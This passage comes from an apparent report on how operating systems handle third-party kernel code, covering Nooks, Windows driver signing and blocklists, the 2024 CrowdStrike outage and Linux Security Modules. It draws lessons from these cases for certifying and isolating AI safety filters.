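Nooks prevented 99 per cent of the crashes but was less good at keeping the components working. It could not detect when a network driver had stopped sending data. Restarting the file system lost or damaged files in 90 per cent of cases. This fell to 10 per cent after the researchers made Nooks save pending data to disk before the restart.

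The performance overhead depended on how often a component and the kernel called each other. Playing music was as fast as before. Network throughput fell by only 3 per cent, but sending data used 82 per cent of the processor's time, up from 39. The web server ran at less than half its normal speed.

These are impressive results against accidents. Swift and colleagues designed Nooks "for mistakes, not abuse", and a malicious driver could easily bypass it because the driver still ran with the processor's full privileges. Someone isolating an AI safety add-on would need to decide whether they were guarding against bugs or malice, since a design that copes well with a buggy filter may do nothing about a hostile one. Swift and colleagues include virus detectors among the add-on components they discuss, and this type of product was behind the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

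### Who could sign a Windows driver

Windows has relied mainly on code signing to keep malicious drivers out. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026), a Microsoft announcement, dates the first arrangement for outside suppliers to the early 2000s. Under this "cross-signing" programme, a company that wanted to publish drivers bought a certificate from an outside certificate authority, a business that verifies identities. The company could then sign its own drivers without sending them to Microsoft, and Windows accepted them because Microsoft had countersigned the authority's certificate.

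Some authorities checked their customers more carefully than others, and Waxman writes that the programme gave "zero assurances" about the security or compatibility of the code. Each publisher also had to protect its own signing key. Thieves stole some of these keys and could then sign any code in the publisher's name.

Microsoft made signatures compulsory for kernel drivers in the 64-bit editions of Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007. Attackers then had to obtain a certificate or steal a key, but any publisher with a cross-signed certificate could still meet this requirement. In 2016 Microsoft began requiring its own signature on new drivers for Windows 10. It exempted computers upgraded from an earlier version and drivers signed with older certificates, so cross-signed drivers continued to load on many machines.

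Microsoft's Windows Hardware Compatibility Program requires more of a supplier. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, the supplier registers with a certificate that proves its identity, runs a set of Microsoft's tests on the driver and submits the results. Microsoft also scans the driver for malware. If the driver passes these checks, Microsoft signs it with a key that never leaves Microsoft's control, so stealing a supplier's key is no longer enough to produce a driver that Windows will accept.

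### Malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature

Certification did not keep out every malicious driver. In June 2021, Karsten Hahn of the German security firm G Data found that Microsoft had signed one called Netfilter, which redirected network traffic. Its distributor had submitted it through Microsoft's normal certification programme. Microsoft suspended the distributor's account and said the activity was aimed at online gaming in China.

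In December 2022 Microsoft suspended several developer accounts after the security companies SentinelOne, Mandiant and Sophos reported that attackers were using Microsoft-signed drivers, in some cases to shut down security software. In July 2023 Sophos reported finding 133 malicious drivers with valid signatures. Microsoft had signed about 100 of them through its certification programme.

The checks probably could never have stopped a determined supplier. A malware scan can miss new malicious code. Compatibility tests show whether a driver works properly with Windows, and a malicious driver may pass them. Verifying a company's identity gives Microsoft an account to suspend after abuse is discovered, but it reveals little about the company's intentions.

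A signature from this programme therefore shows that Microsoft received this exact file from a registered publisher and that the file passed certain checks on a certain date. A cross-signed driver's signature shows less, because Microsoft need not have seen the file. Neither signature shows that the code is safe, and the same problem arose again in 2026 with AI packages that were signed but malicious.

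### Genuine drivers with known flaws

An attacker can avoid the certification process by using somebody else's driver. Some genuine drivers carry out powerful operations for programs that should not be able to request them, usually because the driver's author did not anticipate hostile programs. An attacker who already has administrator rights on a computer can install one of these drivers and use it to perform those operations. According to The FPS Review's *Microsoft’s April 2026 Windows Update Ends Trust for Cross-Signed Kernel Drivers*, attackers use the kernel access they gain to disable security tools.

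A flawed driver with a valid signature can get an administrator past two defences. Windows does not normally let even administrators load unsigned code into the kernel, and security products are designed to resist being switched off by other programs.

Microsoft's main answer is a blocklist of driver versions with known vulnerabilities. Windows refuses to load a listed version if the blocklist is on, and Microsoft turned it on by default with the 2022 update to Windows 11. But in October 2022 the technology site Ars Technica reported that Windows 10 computers had gone almost three years without proper updates to the blocklist. Microsoft acknowledged a gap in synchronising the list across versions of Windows and said it had fixed this.

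Microsoft can also take a long time to add a driver to the list. Its *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* describes how Windows blocked a driver that several backup programs used. The flaw's public catalogue number dates from 2023, but Windows began blocking the vulnerable versions only with updates released on 14 April 2026.

Microsoft might hesitate partly because of the consequences for users. After the update, an affected backup program could still create a full backup, but it might fail when the owner tried to open or restore one. Someone could have kept making backups every night and discovered the problem only after losing their files. Microsoft told customers to update their backup software, which works only if the supplier has released a corrected version.

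### The end of default trust in cross-signed drivers

A blocklist leaves every driver trusted until somebody finds a flaw in it and Microsoft blocks it. In April 2026 Microsoft reversed this default for cross-signed drivers. It had closed the cross-signing programme in 2021 and all the certificates had since expired, but Windows still accepted many drivers signed while the certificates were valid. Under the new policy, the kernel loads a driver only if it has passed Microsoft's certification or is on an allow list of reputable older drivers. Microsoft compiled the list using billions of records, collected over two years, of which drivers people's computers loaded.

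The policy covers Windows Server 2025 and Windows 11 from version 24H2 onwards. It starts in an evaluation mode, in which Windows records any driver it would have blocked but still lets it run. Before Windows would enforce the policy automatically, a computer originally had to complete 100 hours of use and three restarts (two for a server) without loading any such driver. If one loaded during the evaluation, the count went back to zero.

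This makes the change much less disruptive, but Windows enforces the policy only on computers where it has detected no need for an exception. The policy may therefore never take effect on a computer that regularly uses an unapproved driver, which would leave that computer exposed to other old drivers as well, including ones its owner has never installed.

Rarely used equipment is also a problem, although Waxman presents evaluation mode as protection for people who need an old driver only occasionally. The 100 hours amount to about two and a half weeks of office use, and a scanner used once a year would probably not be connected during that time. A reader commenting on OSnews asked about this situation, and another worried about an oscilloscope that works only with Windows. The OSnews article itself still concluded that the change made sense. Techzine, relaying a report by The Register, also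 warned that some older hardware might stop working if its maker no longer issues updates.

An organisation that controls its computers' Secure Boot keys can sign its own policy to allow particular private drivers. Ordinary owners cannot allow an individual driver themselves. They can either turn the whole policy off or ask the supplier to get the driver certified.

### Enforcement since April 2026

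Microsoft soon raised the evaluation period from 100 to 250 hours, starting with the 9 June update, according to an editor's note added to Waxman's announcement that month. The longer period, roughly six weeks of office use, makes Windows more likely to detect a device that is used only occasionally, but it delays protection for everyone else.

The policy then interfered with repairs. An entry added on 22 July to Microsoft's Windows update notes, *June 23, 2026—KB5095093 (OS Builds 26200.8737 and 26100.8737) Preview* (2026), reports that the policy could stop a computer from starting from older recovery media, or prevent its owner from restoring or reinstalling the system. Microsoft fixed this by changing how Windows enforces the policy, and said that the protection against untrusted drivers remained in place.

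The fix seems to have made the policy easier to turn off. Originally, someone had to disable Secure Boot in the computer's firmware settings to do so. Microsoft explained in an earlier version of its policy page that this was meant to prevent malicious software with administrator rights from tampering with the policy. On computers with the July 2026 update or a later one, an administrator can turn the policy off from within Windows, and the change takes effect after a restart. This weakens the policy's protection, since attackers who reuse flawed drivers typically have administrator rights already.

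The rules are stricter than before, but the policy page gives no figure for how many computers have reached enforcement, so it is hard to judge how much the change has achieved. Whether the rules matter on a particular computer depends on what its owner has plugged in and how often.

In December 2026, Microsoft confirmed that some Windows 11 computers could not start because of an old driver left behind by disc-burning software. Tyson (2026), in *Windows 11 lockouts being caused by legacy optical disc driver, says Microsoft*, reports that the driver came with old programs from Adobe, Roxio, Corel and Sonic, and that it clashed with Windows updates released since October. KBY Technologies' *PxHlpa64.sys Windows 11 Boot Loop* adds that the fault appears when virtualisation-based security is on. This feature uses the processor's support for virtual machines to protect sensitive parts of Windows.

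The problem is more likely to be connected with memory integrity, a kernel protection that depends on virtualisation-based security, than with the April policy. Nothing indicates that the policy was responsible. According to the forum copy of a Microsoft post titled *Microsoft expanding memory integrity protection across Windows 11 devices*, Microsoft planned to extend memory integrity to more computers from October 2026. Some owners, many of whom had probably not burned a disc in years, had to rename the driver's file from a recovery screen before they could use their computers again.

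### Why withdrawing trust took two decades

Microsoft began cross-signing drivers in the early 2000s and ended default trust in them in 2026. It had recognised the programme's weaknesses and introduced a stricter rule for new drivers by 2016. Default trust lasted another decade mostly because of the drivers people were already using.

Each of those drivers belonged to a device or program that somebody had paid for. Its supplier might have dropped the product or gone out of business, leaving nobody to submit a new version for certification. If Windows then refused the old version, the owner would blame Microsoft, because the product had worked the day before. The same owner wouldn't notice an attack that blocking the driver had prevented. With tens of thousands of drivers in circulation, Microsoft also had to find out which ones people still depended on before it could safely remove the rest.

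Openness contributed to this problem. A single manufacturer could have listed all its flawed drivers and replaced them on its own schedule. Microsoft let outside authorities admit suppliers and let those suppliers sign their own code, so it no longer knew much of what it had agreed to trust. The allow list of 2026 was partly an attempt to regain that knowledge.

AI safety add-ons may be easier to replace than drivers, since they are usually software and an operator can often switch suppliers without discarding a working device. But an operator who depends on a particular filter to meet a legal or contractual duty will not want the host to reject it suddenly. If a standard set an expiry date for every admission from the start, suppliers would at least have to seek renewal while they were still in business.

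## Security products in the Windows kernel: the CrowdStrike outage

Security products are the closest match for AI safety add-ons among the third-party software that has run in the Windows kernel. Like those add-ons, an antivirus program inspects activity on its host and blocks whatever looks harmful. Customers also want it to have a lot of access, which few would want for a printer driver.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to one of these products, CrowdStrike's Falcon, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 per cent of Windows computers crashed, but many of those belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

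Falcon is an endpoint detection and response product. Besides scanning files, it records what programs on a computer do and looks for patterns that suggest an attack. The part installed on each computer, called the sensor, includes several kernel drivers.

### Why security vendors wanted to be in the kernel

Eight days after the outage, Microsoft explained why security products use kernel drivers in *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*. A kernel driver can detect when any program starts or any file changes, and it can block some of these actions before they happen. It can also load early enough in start-up to catch rootkits that would otherwise start first. Some work, such as analysing heavy network traffic, may run faster in the kernel.

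Kernel access also makes a product harder to switch off, even for an attacker who has gained administrator rights.

Sophos, a British security company, had five kernel drivers in 2024. Watkiss explains in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* that two of them monitored files and programs, two handled network traffic and one loaded early in startup. When a program tried to do something that needed checking, a driver could suspend the action until a Sophos service outside the kernel returned a decision. A check on an AI agent's tool calls works in much the same way.

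Windows required a product to have an early-loading driver before it could register as the computer's antivirus program and turn off Microsoft Defender, Microsoft's own security product. A vendor that stayed out of the kernel completely could not replace Defender, so it would be unfair to blame vendors alone for the amount of security code in the kernel.

Because a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, Microsoft recommended that security products keep only a small component there to collect data and enforce decisions. The rest of the product, including the code that reads updates, could run outside the kernel. Microsoft had already moved its own code for reading font files out of the kernel, but CrowdStrike's driver still read its content updates in the kernel.

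### The twenty-first value

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor, which contained new code, and between versions it sent out small content files with new patterns for the existing code to look for. The content files let the company respond to a new kind of attack without releasing new software.

The fault began in February 2024, when sensor version 7.11 introduced a new category of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes and other channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the category's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

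This had no effect for months because all the early patterns had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look at the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, and one of them required a specific match in field 21.

CrowdStrike's validation program approved the new file after checking it against the definition, which had 21 fields. The next time Windows notified a sensor of the relevant kind of activity, the sensor tried to read the twenty-first entry in a list of 20. Each entry was the memory address of a value, so the sensor treated whatever lay beyond the end of the list as another address and tried to read from there. The address was invalid, and Windows halted the computer.

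Microsoft examined crash reports that customers chose to share and reached the same conclusion. It found that the driver checked the address before using it, but only to make sure it was not zero. The driver should also have compared the position it was reading with the length of the list. CrowdStrike added this check on 25 July.

Several kinds of testing had missed the mismatch. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases for the new category had a wildcard in field 21. A stress test used a pattern that matched any value, so it could not reveal the problem either. Later patterns went through the validation program, but CrowdStrike did not run each one in the code that would interpret it on customers' computers. Doing that on a single Windows machine would probably have exposed the fault.

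Macs and Linux computers were unaffected because, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes, they did not use this content file.

### Why driver certification did not help

The driver had passed Microsoft's certification. According to CrowdStrike, every new version of its Windows sensor goes through this certification, and the tests use the latest content files available at the time. But the file that caused the outage was written later, and CrowdStrike distributed it through its own channel. A driver distributed through Windows Update would also have gone through Microsoft's gradual release process.

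CrowdStrike accurately describes these files as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". The data still determined what the certified code did, so an update can be dangerous even if it contains no new code.

This is probably the most useful part of the case for anyone planning to certify AI safety add-ons. The supplier of an AI filter might change the filter's list of forbidden topics, or replace the model that makes the decisions, without changing the tested software. Certifying the software would then give little assurance about how the filter behaves. But certifying every change would be slow, and security companies and filter suppliers both need to respond quickly to new attacks.

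### Repairing computers by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, so computers that connected after that did not receive it, but the withdrawal did not repair computers that already had it. Many of them restarted, loaded the driver early in start-up, read the same file and crashed again.

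Some computers stayed on long enough to download the correction. For the rest, CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave a manual workaround. Somebody had to start each computer in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file, often in person. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need its recovery key. An organisation with thousands of computers in different offices could not do this quickly.

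By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 per cent of its level before the update. CrowdStrike normally sees this number vary by about 1 per cent from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. The recovery took ten days, although the file that caused the outage was available for little more than an hour.

Early loading is useful against rootkits, but here it meant that the faulty component ran before anyone could remove it remotely. If an AI filter on a separate server crashed, its operator could still log in to the host and disconnect the filter. Until then, the service might stop if the host was set to fail closed.

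An invalid memory read can sometimes help an attacker, so researchers examined whether this one was exploitable. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used it to gain extra privileges or run code remotely. The flaw let the sensor read memory it should not have, but not write to it. CrowdStrike had an interest in this conclusion, although it says others reviewed the analysis.

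The outage shows how much damage an ordinary mistake can do when a component has kernel access and its supplier updates every customer at once. It is poor evidence that third-party add-ons widen the attack surface, because no attacker was involved.

### Antivirus programs as targets

An antivirus program has to open files that users should avoid. To decide whether a file is malicious, it may need to unpack a compressed archive or read a complicated document format, and an attacker may have designed the file to exploit a mistake in the code that does this.

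In June 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, published several serious flaws in Symantec's scanning engine. They affected both Symantec's business products and its Norton consumer products, which used the same engine. On Windows, the engine unpacked some kinds of compressed programs inside the kernel, so a malicious file could corrupt kernel memory and give an attacker control of the computer.

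The scanner examined incoming files automatically, so receiving an email could be enough for an attack to succeed. The security product therefore exposed even users who avoided opening strange attachments. Ormandy also found that Symantec had included open-source code in its products without updating it for at least seven years. Symantec released fixes.

This kind of scanner would have a high weight in the attack surface measure described earlier. The potential damage is great because the code runs with full control of the machine, and the attacker's effort is low because anyone can send an email. An AI input filter also has to read text from strangers, but its weight would depend mostly on what else it can access. A filter that can only return a verdict offers an attacker much less than one that holds passwords for the payment system.

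Attackers can also misuse a security company's legitimate code. Elastic, which sells a competing product, reports that attackers abused a signed driver from the antivirus maker Avast in intrusions involving the Cuba ransomware.

Microsoft's own security product, Defender, has had similar problems. In June 2026, *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a flaw called RoguePlanet that gave attackers full control of computers running either version of Windows. *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how, by September, a researcher had reported a way around Microsoft's latest fix. This was the third in a series of connected flaws.

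Defender comes from the same company as Windows, so closing Windows to outside security products would not have prevented these flaws. They seem to result more from the work itself, since security software must process hostile input while having extensive access to the computer. And if everyone used Defender, a single flaw in it would expose every Windows computer.

### The dispute over access

Microsoft tried to limit what security vendors did in the kernel long before the CrowdStrike outage. Some vendors' products altered the kernel's code or data because Windows offered no official way to intercept certain events. Microsoft introduced Kernel Patch Protection, usually called PatchGuard, in 64-bit versions of Windows. It halts the computer if it detects such a change.

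Symantec and McAfee objected strongly to PatchGuard in 2006, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. They argued that it would disable useful features of their products, such as protection against tampering, and that determined attackers would find ways around it anyway. McAfee made its case in a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*. Sophos, another security vendor, disagreed and said publicly that Microsoft did not need to open up PatchGuard.

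Microsoft's motives looked suspicious because it had begun selling its own antivirus subscription, Windows Live OneCare, earlier that year. A company that controls the operating system could restrict its rivals for good security reasons and still benefit commercially, so outsiders would find it hard to tell how much each consideration had influenced the decision.

The European Commission was also concerned. In October 2006 Microsoft agreed to provide new official interfaces for security products, and it delivered the first with a 2008 update to Vista. Microsoft kept PatchGuard. Vendors could still run drivers in the kernel, but they had to use Microsoft's interfaces instead of modifying Windows.

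In December 2009, alongside the settlement of a Commission case about web browsers, Microsoft published an undertaking on how its products would work with those of other companies. In it, Microsoft promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and to make them available to competing security products.

This undertaking became controversial again after the CrowdStrike outage. A Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's agreement with the Commission prevented it from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off its own system. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements as long as it respected competition law, and that Microsoft had never told the Commission of this concern.

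The Commission's argument is stronger. The undertaking required equal access, which did not have to be kernel access. Microsoft could have moved every vendor out of the kernel as long as it moved Defender out too and gave its competitors the same replacement. In practice, though, no replacement good enough for every vendor existed yet.

Apple had already made such a change. Watkiss recalls that it introduced new interfaces for security products, gave vendors a year to adopt them, and then removed kernel access for every vendor in the next major version of macOS. Apple was in an easier position than Microsoft because it had no antivirus business of its own to favour.

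A similar dispute could arise over AI safety add-ons. A company that runs an AI platform and sells its own filter would have reasons to restrict competing filters, and some of those reasons might be sound. If the company's own filter had to use the same published interface as competing filters, favouritism would be easier to detect.

### Releasing updates in stages

CrowdStrike could have limited the outage without moving its software out of the kernel. It sent the new content file to customers' computers in one release, and customers who delayed new versions of the sensor still received content updates immediately.

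CrowdStrike now releases each new set of patterns in stages. It first tries the set on a small number of computers. If they work normally, it sends the set to successively larger groups, waiting before each step to check for crashes or false alarms. It can withdraw the set at any stage. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new patterns.

If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the computers that eventually crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed the problem before updating the rest, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. That would still have been a serious incident, but it probably would not have disrupted airlines around the world.

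Releasing an update to one group of computers at a time delays protection. If attackers are already using a new technique, computers in the last group remain exposed to it while the first group tests the update. A supplier could shorten the waiting periods in an emergency, but people make more mistakes when they hurry.

CrowdStrike also changed the tool that builds the sensor so that, from 27 July, it checked the number of fields. The company hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began testing every new pattern before release.

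Microsoft works with security vendors through the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Active members get access to features such as early loading, which gives Microsoft some power to set conditions. By June 2025, SecurityWeek reported, Microsoft required members to test their plans for handling incidents and to release updates gradually to successive groups, with monitoring to catch problems.

Watkiss argues that gradual release is necessary whether a product uses its own drivers or facilities built into Windows, because the product's updates change how the computer behaves in either case. The same reasoning applies to an AI filter on a remote server. A bad update could make the filter block every customer's messages, leaving the service unusable even though nothing had crashed.

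### The Windows endpoint security platform

Microsoft brought security companies and government officials together in September 2024 to discuss how to prevent another outage. It then began work on the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of interfaces that give security products much of the information they previously got through their own kernel drivers.

Microsoft announced in June 2025 that a private preview of its Windows security platform would begin in July. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) lists eight partners, including CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET and Sophos. David Weston, the Microsoft executive who announced the platform, said their products would be able to run outside the kernel "just as apps do".

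Microsoft involved competitors in the design, partly because of the earlier dispute. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reports that dozens of vendors contributed, and quotes Microsoft as saying the process "has to be equal and transparent". In *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026), Cimpanu writes that Microsoft involved them to avoid accusations that it favoured Defender.

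The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), a product can subscribe to events in four areas: files, processes (running programs), the registry (where Windows stores its settings), and Object Manager (which keeps track of resources such as devices and open files). Windows notifies the product of these events, and the product can block them.

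Windows has recovery mechanisms intended to restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up. They address the worst problem in the 2024 outage, which was that computers crashed repeatedly before they could download the correction.

Microsoft now supplies the component that remains in the kernel. Elastic examined the preview and found a Windows driver that notifies a security product outside the kernel when a process is starting. This should reduce the number of outside companies whose mistakes can crash Windows, because several vendors can share one driver instead of each writing their own. However, a serious flaw in Microsoft's driver could affect every product that uses it.

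Customers were only starting to benefit in late 2026. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products that use the platform by the end of the year. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft Defender were due in the first quarter of 2027, and ESET's product was due in February. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI gave dates in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's use of the platform matters for competition because at least part of Defender will have to rely on the same platform as its competitors.

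### What vendors still need drivers for

The new products will stay partly in the kernel. Cimpanu writes that they will "partially transition" out of it. A CrowdStrike executive quoted by Microsoft said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already have, and Bitdefender called the platform an alternative foundation.

After the September 2024 meeting, Watkiss described eight functions that Sophos thought Windows might provide so that vendors would need fewer drivers. The comparison below shows how they match the areas Microsoft named when it released the platform.

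| Function Sophos suggested in 2024 | Areas named for the November 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Allow or block access to files | Included |
| Allow or block access to the registry | Included |
| Monitor and control processes | Included |
| Inspect, block and redirect network traffic | Not named |
| Stop unauthorised kernel drivers from loading | Not named |
| Attach tamper-proof records to files and processes | Not named |
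| Monitor calls that programs make to Windows | Not named |
| Protect the security product from being disabled or removed | Not named |

Microsoft gave its four areas as examples, so the platform may do more than the right-hand column suggests. It can also cover an area without providing everything a vendor wants. Sophos, for instance, needs enough detail about file changes to recognise ransomware encrypting documents, even when the ransomware writes the encrypted version to a new file and then deletes the original.

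Network traffic is an obvious gap. Two of Sophos's five drivers handled it in 2024, and the company will probably have to keep them unless Windows offers another way to inspect and redirect traffic.

Protection against other drivers could matter more. Watkiss points out that a kernel driver can shut down any program, including a security product that Windows specially protects. If a security company moves its product out of the kernel while attackers can still load a flawed driver there, the attackers may have more power than the product meant to stop them. Microsoft's stricter policy on old drivers, introduced in April 2026, should therefore make it safer for security products to leave the kernel, at least on computers where Windows enforces the policy.

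Vendors also have to support customers who use older versions of Windows. Sophos faced a similar problem on Linux when it replaced its own file-scanning driver with an official interface. Different versions of Linux adopted the interface at different times, so the company had to maintain both methods during the transition. Security vendors may have to do the same on Windows, which could give them more code to test than before for a few years.

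## Linux Security Modules: a common interface for outside security code

Linux developers began designing a common interface for security code in 2001, 25 years before Microsoft released its Windows endpoint security platform. The interface, Linux Security Modules (LSM), is still in use. It is a closer precedent for AI safety standards than an expansion bus because its only purpose is to let people attach extra checks to a host.

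### Rival patches

Linux's ordinary checks let a file's owner decide who can open it. But a program normally runs with all the rights of the person using it, so an attacker who takes over someone's PDF reader can read that person's saved passwords. By 2001 several projects had built stricter controls, in which an administrator's policy limits what each program can do.

The kernel gave these projects no proper way to attach their checks. Some wrote loadable modules that intercepted programs' system calls. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) explain in *Linux Security Modules* that such a module had to look up the requested file itself, duplicating the kernel's work, and that the file could change between the module's check and the kernel's use of it. Many projects therefore changed the kernel's source code, and each maintained its own patch.

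At a meeting of kernel developers in 2001, the NSA presented one such project, Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), and argued that the standard kernel needed something similar. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, seemed to agree but did not want to choose between the rival projects. *Linux Security Module Framework*, a companion paper, attributes his reluctance partly to a lack of expertise in sophisticated security policy. He asked for a general framework that would let people switch security models just by loading a different module. It also had to be simple and efficient and require few changes to the kernel.

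Most projects only needed the framework to deny access that Linux would normally allow, but a few wanted it to grant access that Linux would deny, and some wanted audit records. Supporting all of this would have required more changes than the kernel's developers would accept, so the designers supported only the access control that existing projects needed.

### What happens when a program opens a file

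LSM adds hooks to the kernel. A hook is a call to the security module, placed just before the kernel does something sensitive. Suppose the hijacked PDF reader tries to open the file of saved passwords:

1. The reader asks the kernel to open the file.
2. The kernel finds its own internal record of the file and checks the request for errors.
3. It applies the ordinary ownership checks. The same person owns the file and is running the reader, so the request passes.
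4. The kernel reaches the hook and gives the module the details of the request, including the internal record.
5. The module looks up its policy, which lets the PDF reader open only documents, and returns "deny".
6. The kernel returns an error to the reader and does not open the file.

Because the module and the kernel use the same internal record, the file is much less likely to change after the module checks it and before the kernel uses it.

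If the request had failed at step 3, the kernel would have refused it without consulting the module. Most LSM hooks work this way and can only add restrictions. If *K* is the set of actions that the kernel's ordinary checks allow and *M* is the set that the module allows, the system permits

K ∩ M

which can never be larger than *K*. A module with a careless policy may fail to stop something, but its answers cannot open a file that Linux would otherwise have protected. The main exception is a small group of hooks for an existing Linux feature that divides the administrator's powers into smaller privileges. A module has to be able to grant those privileges, so these hooks can override a refusal.

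The designers chose restrictive hooks largely for practical reasons. The kernel often rejects a request at the first error it finds, so letting modules reverse any decision would have required many more hooks. It would also have meant separating access checks from other code throughout the kernel, which Wright and colleagues expected would "almost certainly entail security bugs".

Restrictive hooks also make it easier to combine modules. If modules can only deny actions, the result is the same whichever one the kernel calls first. If one could grant what another denied, someone would have to decide which takes precedence. The original framework left this problem to the modules, and the first one loaded controlled whether to call any others.

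### The cost of the hooks

Wright and colleagues compared standard kernels with kernels that included LSM.

| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Opening and closing a file, four processors | 2.7% (from 6.94 to 7.13 microseconds) |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 0 to 0.3% |
| Accepting connections to a web server | 5 to 7% |
| The same web server with SELinux loaded | about 16 to 21% |

The web server slowed down more than the designers wanted. They traced most of the slowdown to the hooks on network traffic, since it fell to between 1 and 2 per cent without them. Running SELinux added considerably more overhead than the framework did, so the overhead of a common interface is a poor guide to the overhead of the checks that people attach to it.

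### Searching for missing hooks

A module can't block an action if the kernel never calls the module. This is a risk with LSM because the hooks are scattered through the kernel and any function might touch sensitive data. Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger of IBM built two tools to look for missing hooks.

The first analysis examined the source code. It treated each sensitive object as unchecked until the object had passed through a hook, and reported any route by which an unchecked object could reach a sensitive operation. It produced 524 reports across four parts of the kernel. Most were false alarms, and the researchers could remove about three-quarters of them by identifying a small number of harmless functions. Zhang (2002) reports that the remaining results included some potential vulnerabilities, including one that the team showed was exploitable. In that case, the module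 checked one file, but the kernel then looked the file up again before locking it, so it could lock a different file.

The second tool recorded which checks the kernel made as it ran. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, assumed that most hooks were placed correctly, so inconsistent checks on an operation probably indicated a mistake. They found that an old version of the call for changing a process's groups lacked the hook that protected the current version. Programs could also bypass the relevant hook when changing which process received signals about a file and which signal it received.

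One other finding concerned memory-mapped files, which a program reads as if they were part of its own memory. The kernel did not repeat its check on each read, so a program could keep reading such a file after the policy changed. The Linux developers patched the other problems but left this one because they decided that nobody should memory-map a file that needs a check on every read.

The searches were not exhaustive. The recording tool could find mistakes only in code that ran, and one of the standard test programs covered only about 20 per cent of the kernel. Edwards and colleagues analysed only the file system in detail. But others could run both tools again on later versions, and each correction benefited every module that used the hook. With separate patches, somebody would have had to repeat the work for each project.

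The interface grew from 29 hooks when Linux first included it to 190 by version 4.18.5, according to *Analyzing the Overhead of Filesystem Protection Using Linux Security Modules* (2021). *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) warned that it might still lack hooks for some situations.

### Closing the interface to loadable modules

LSM originally let an administrator load a security module while Linux was running. In 2007 James Morris, one of the framework's designers, proposed requiring all security modules to be compiled into the kernel, and Torvalds accepted the change for version 2.6.24.

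Morris argued in the accompanying note, *Convert LSM into a static interface*, that there was no safe way to unload a security module and that only modules from outside the official source code used the loadable interface. Many of these came without source code, and some were illegal or misused the interface. Some silently diverted SELinux's hooks to themselves, so an interface meant for adding security also gave outside code a convenient way to interfere with the security already there.

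That October, developers argued about the change on the kernel mailing list, in a thread titled *LSM conversion to static interface*. Andreas Gruenbacher replied that the possibility of abuse did not make an interface bad, and that other loadable modules had also done harm without being banned. He has a point about attackers, because anyone who can load an ordinary kernel module can already change whatever they like. The change probably did more to stop careless or aggressive vendors than attackers.

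Thomas Fricaccia worried that customers who had to use a standard kernel for regulatory reasons would be limited to whichever security module their Linux distributor supplied. In *LSM*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Edge (2007) found it hard to imagine a regulation that allowed loading a security module but not rebuilding the kernel. Arjan van de Ven pointed out that outside developers could still add their modules by patching the source code, as some distributors already did with the AppArmor module. But LSM had been meant to make such patches unnecessary.

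Torvalds was willing to reverse the decision if people showed that they needed loadable modules. Two days into the discussion, he complained that nobody had offered a real example. Jan Engelhardt then described MultiAdmin, a module that could let professors manage their students' accounts without having full control of the machine. Morris accepted that this seemed to qualify, and van de Ven offered a patch that would let whoever built the kernel choose whether to allow loadable modules.

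The restriction nevertheless lasted. *Threadbox* (2025), which describes a new tool for confining parts of a program, notes that developers still have to rebuild the kernel and restart the computer to try out a security module. This slows development and makes bugs harder to find.

### BPF programs and the verifier

Since 2020, Linux has again let people add security code at run time, but in a more limited form. BPF loads small programs into a running kernel, which checks each program before running it. Google developers proposed attaching these programs to the LSM hooks. Revest, in *Kernel Runtime Security Instrumentation*, explains that a system's owner could then add new policies without restarting the computer or patching the kernel.

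Some developers worried that this would make the hooks harder to change, because Linux has a firm rule against breaking existing programs. *Impedance matching for BPF and LSM* (Edge, 2020) reports that the rule might apply to hooks once outside programs could depend on them.

The kernel checks BPF programs with a component called the verifier. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how it follows every path through a program and tracks the values each variable could have. The verifier should accept a program only if it can establish that the program will stay within its permitted memory and eventually finish.

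This method rejects some safe programs. In one example, a program has an 800-byte buffer. It first writes *u* bytes, then writes up to 800 − *u* more bytes immediately after them. The last byte can never be beyond position 800, because

u + (800 − u) = 800

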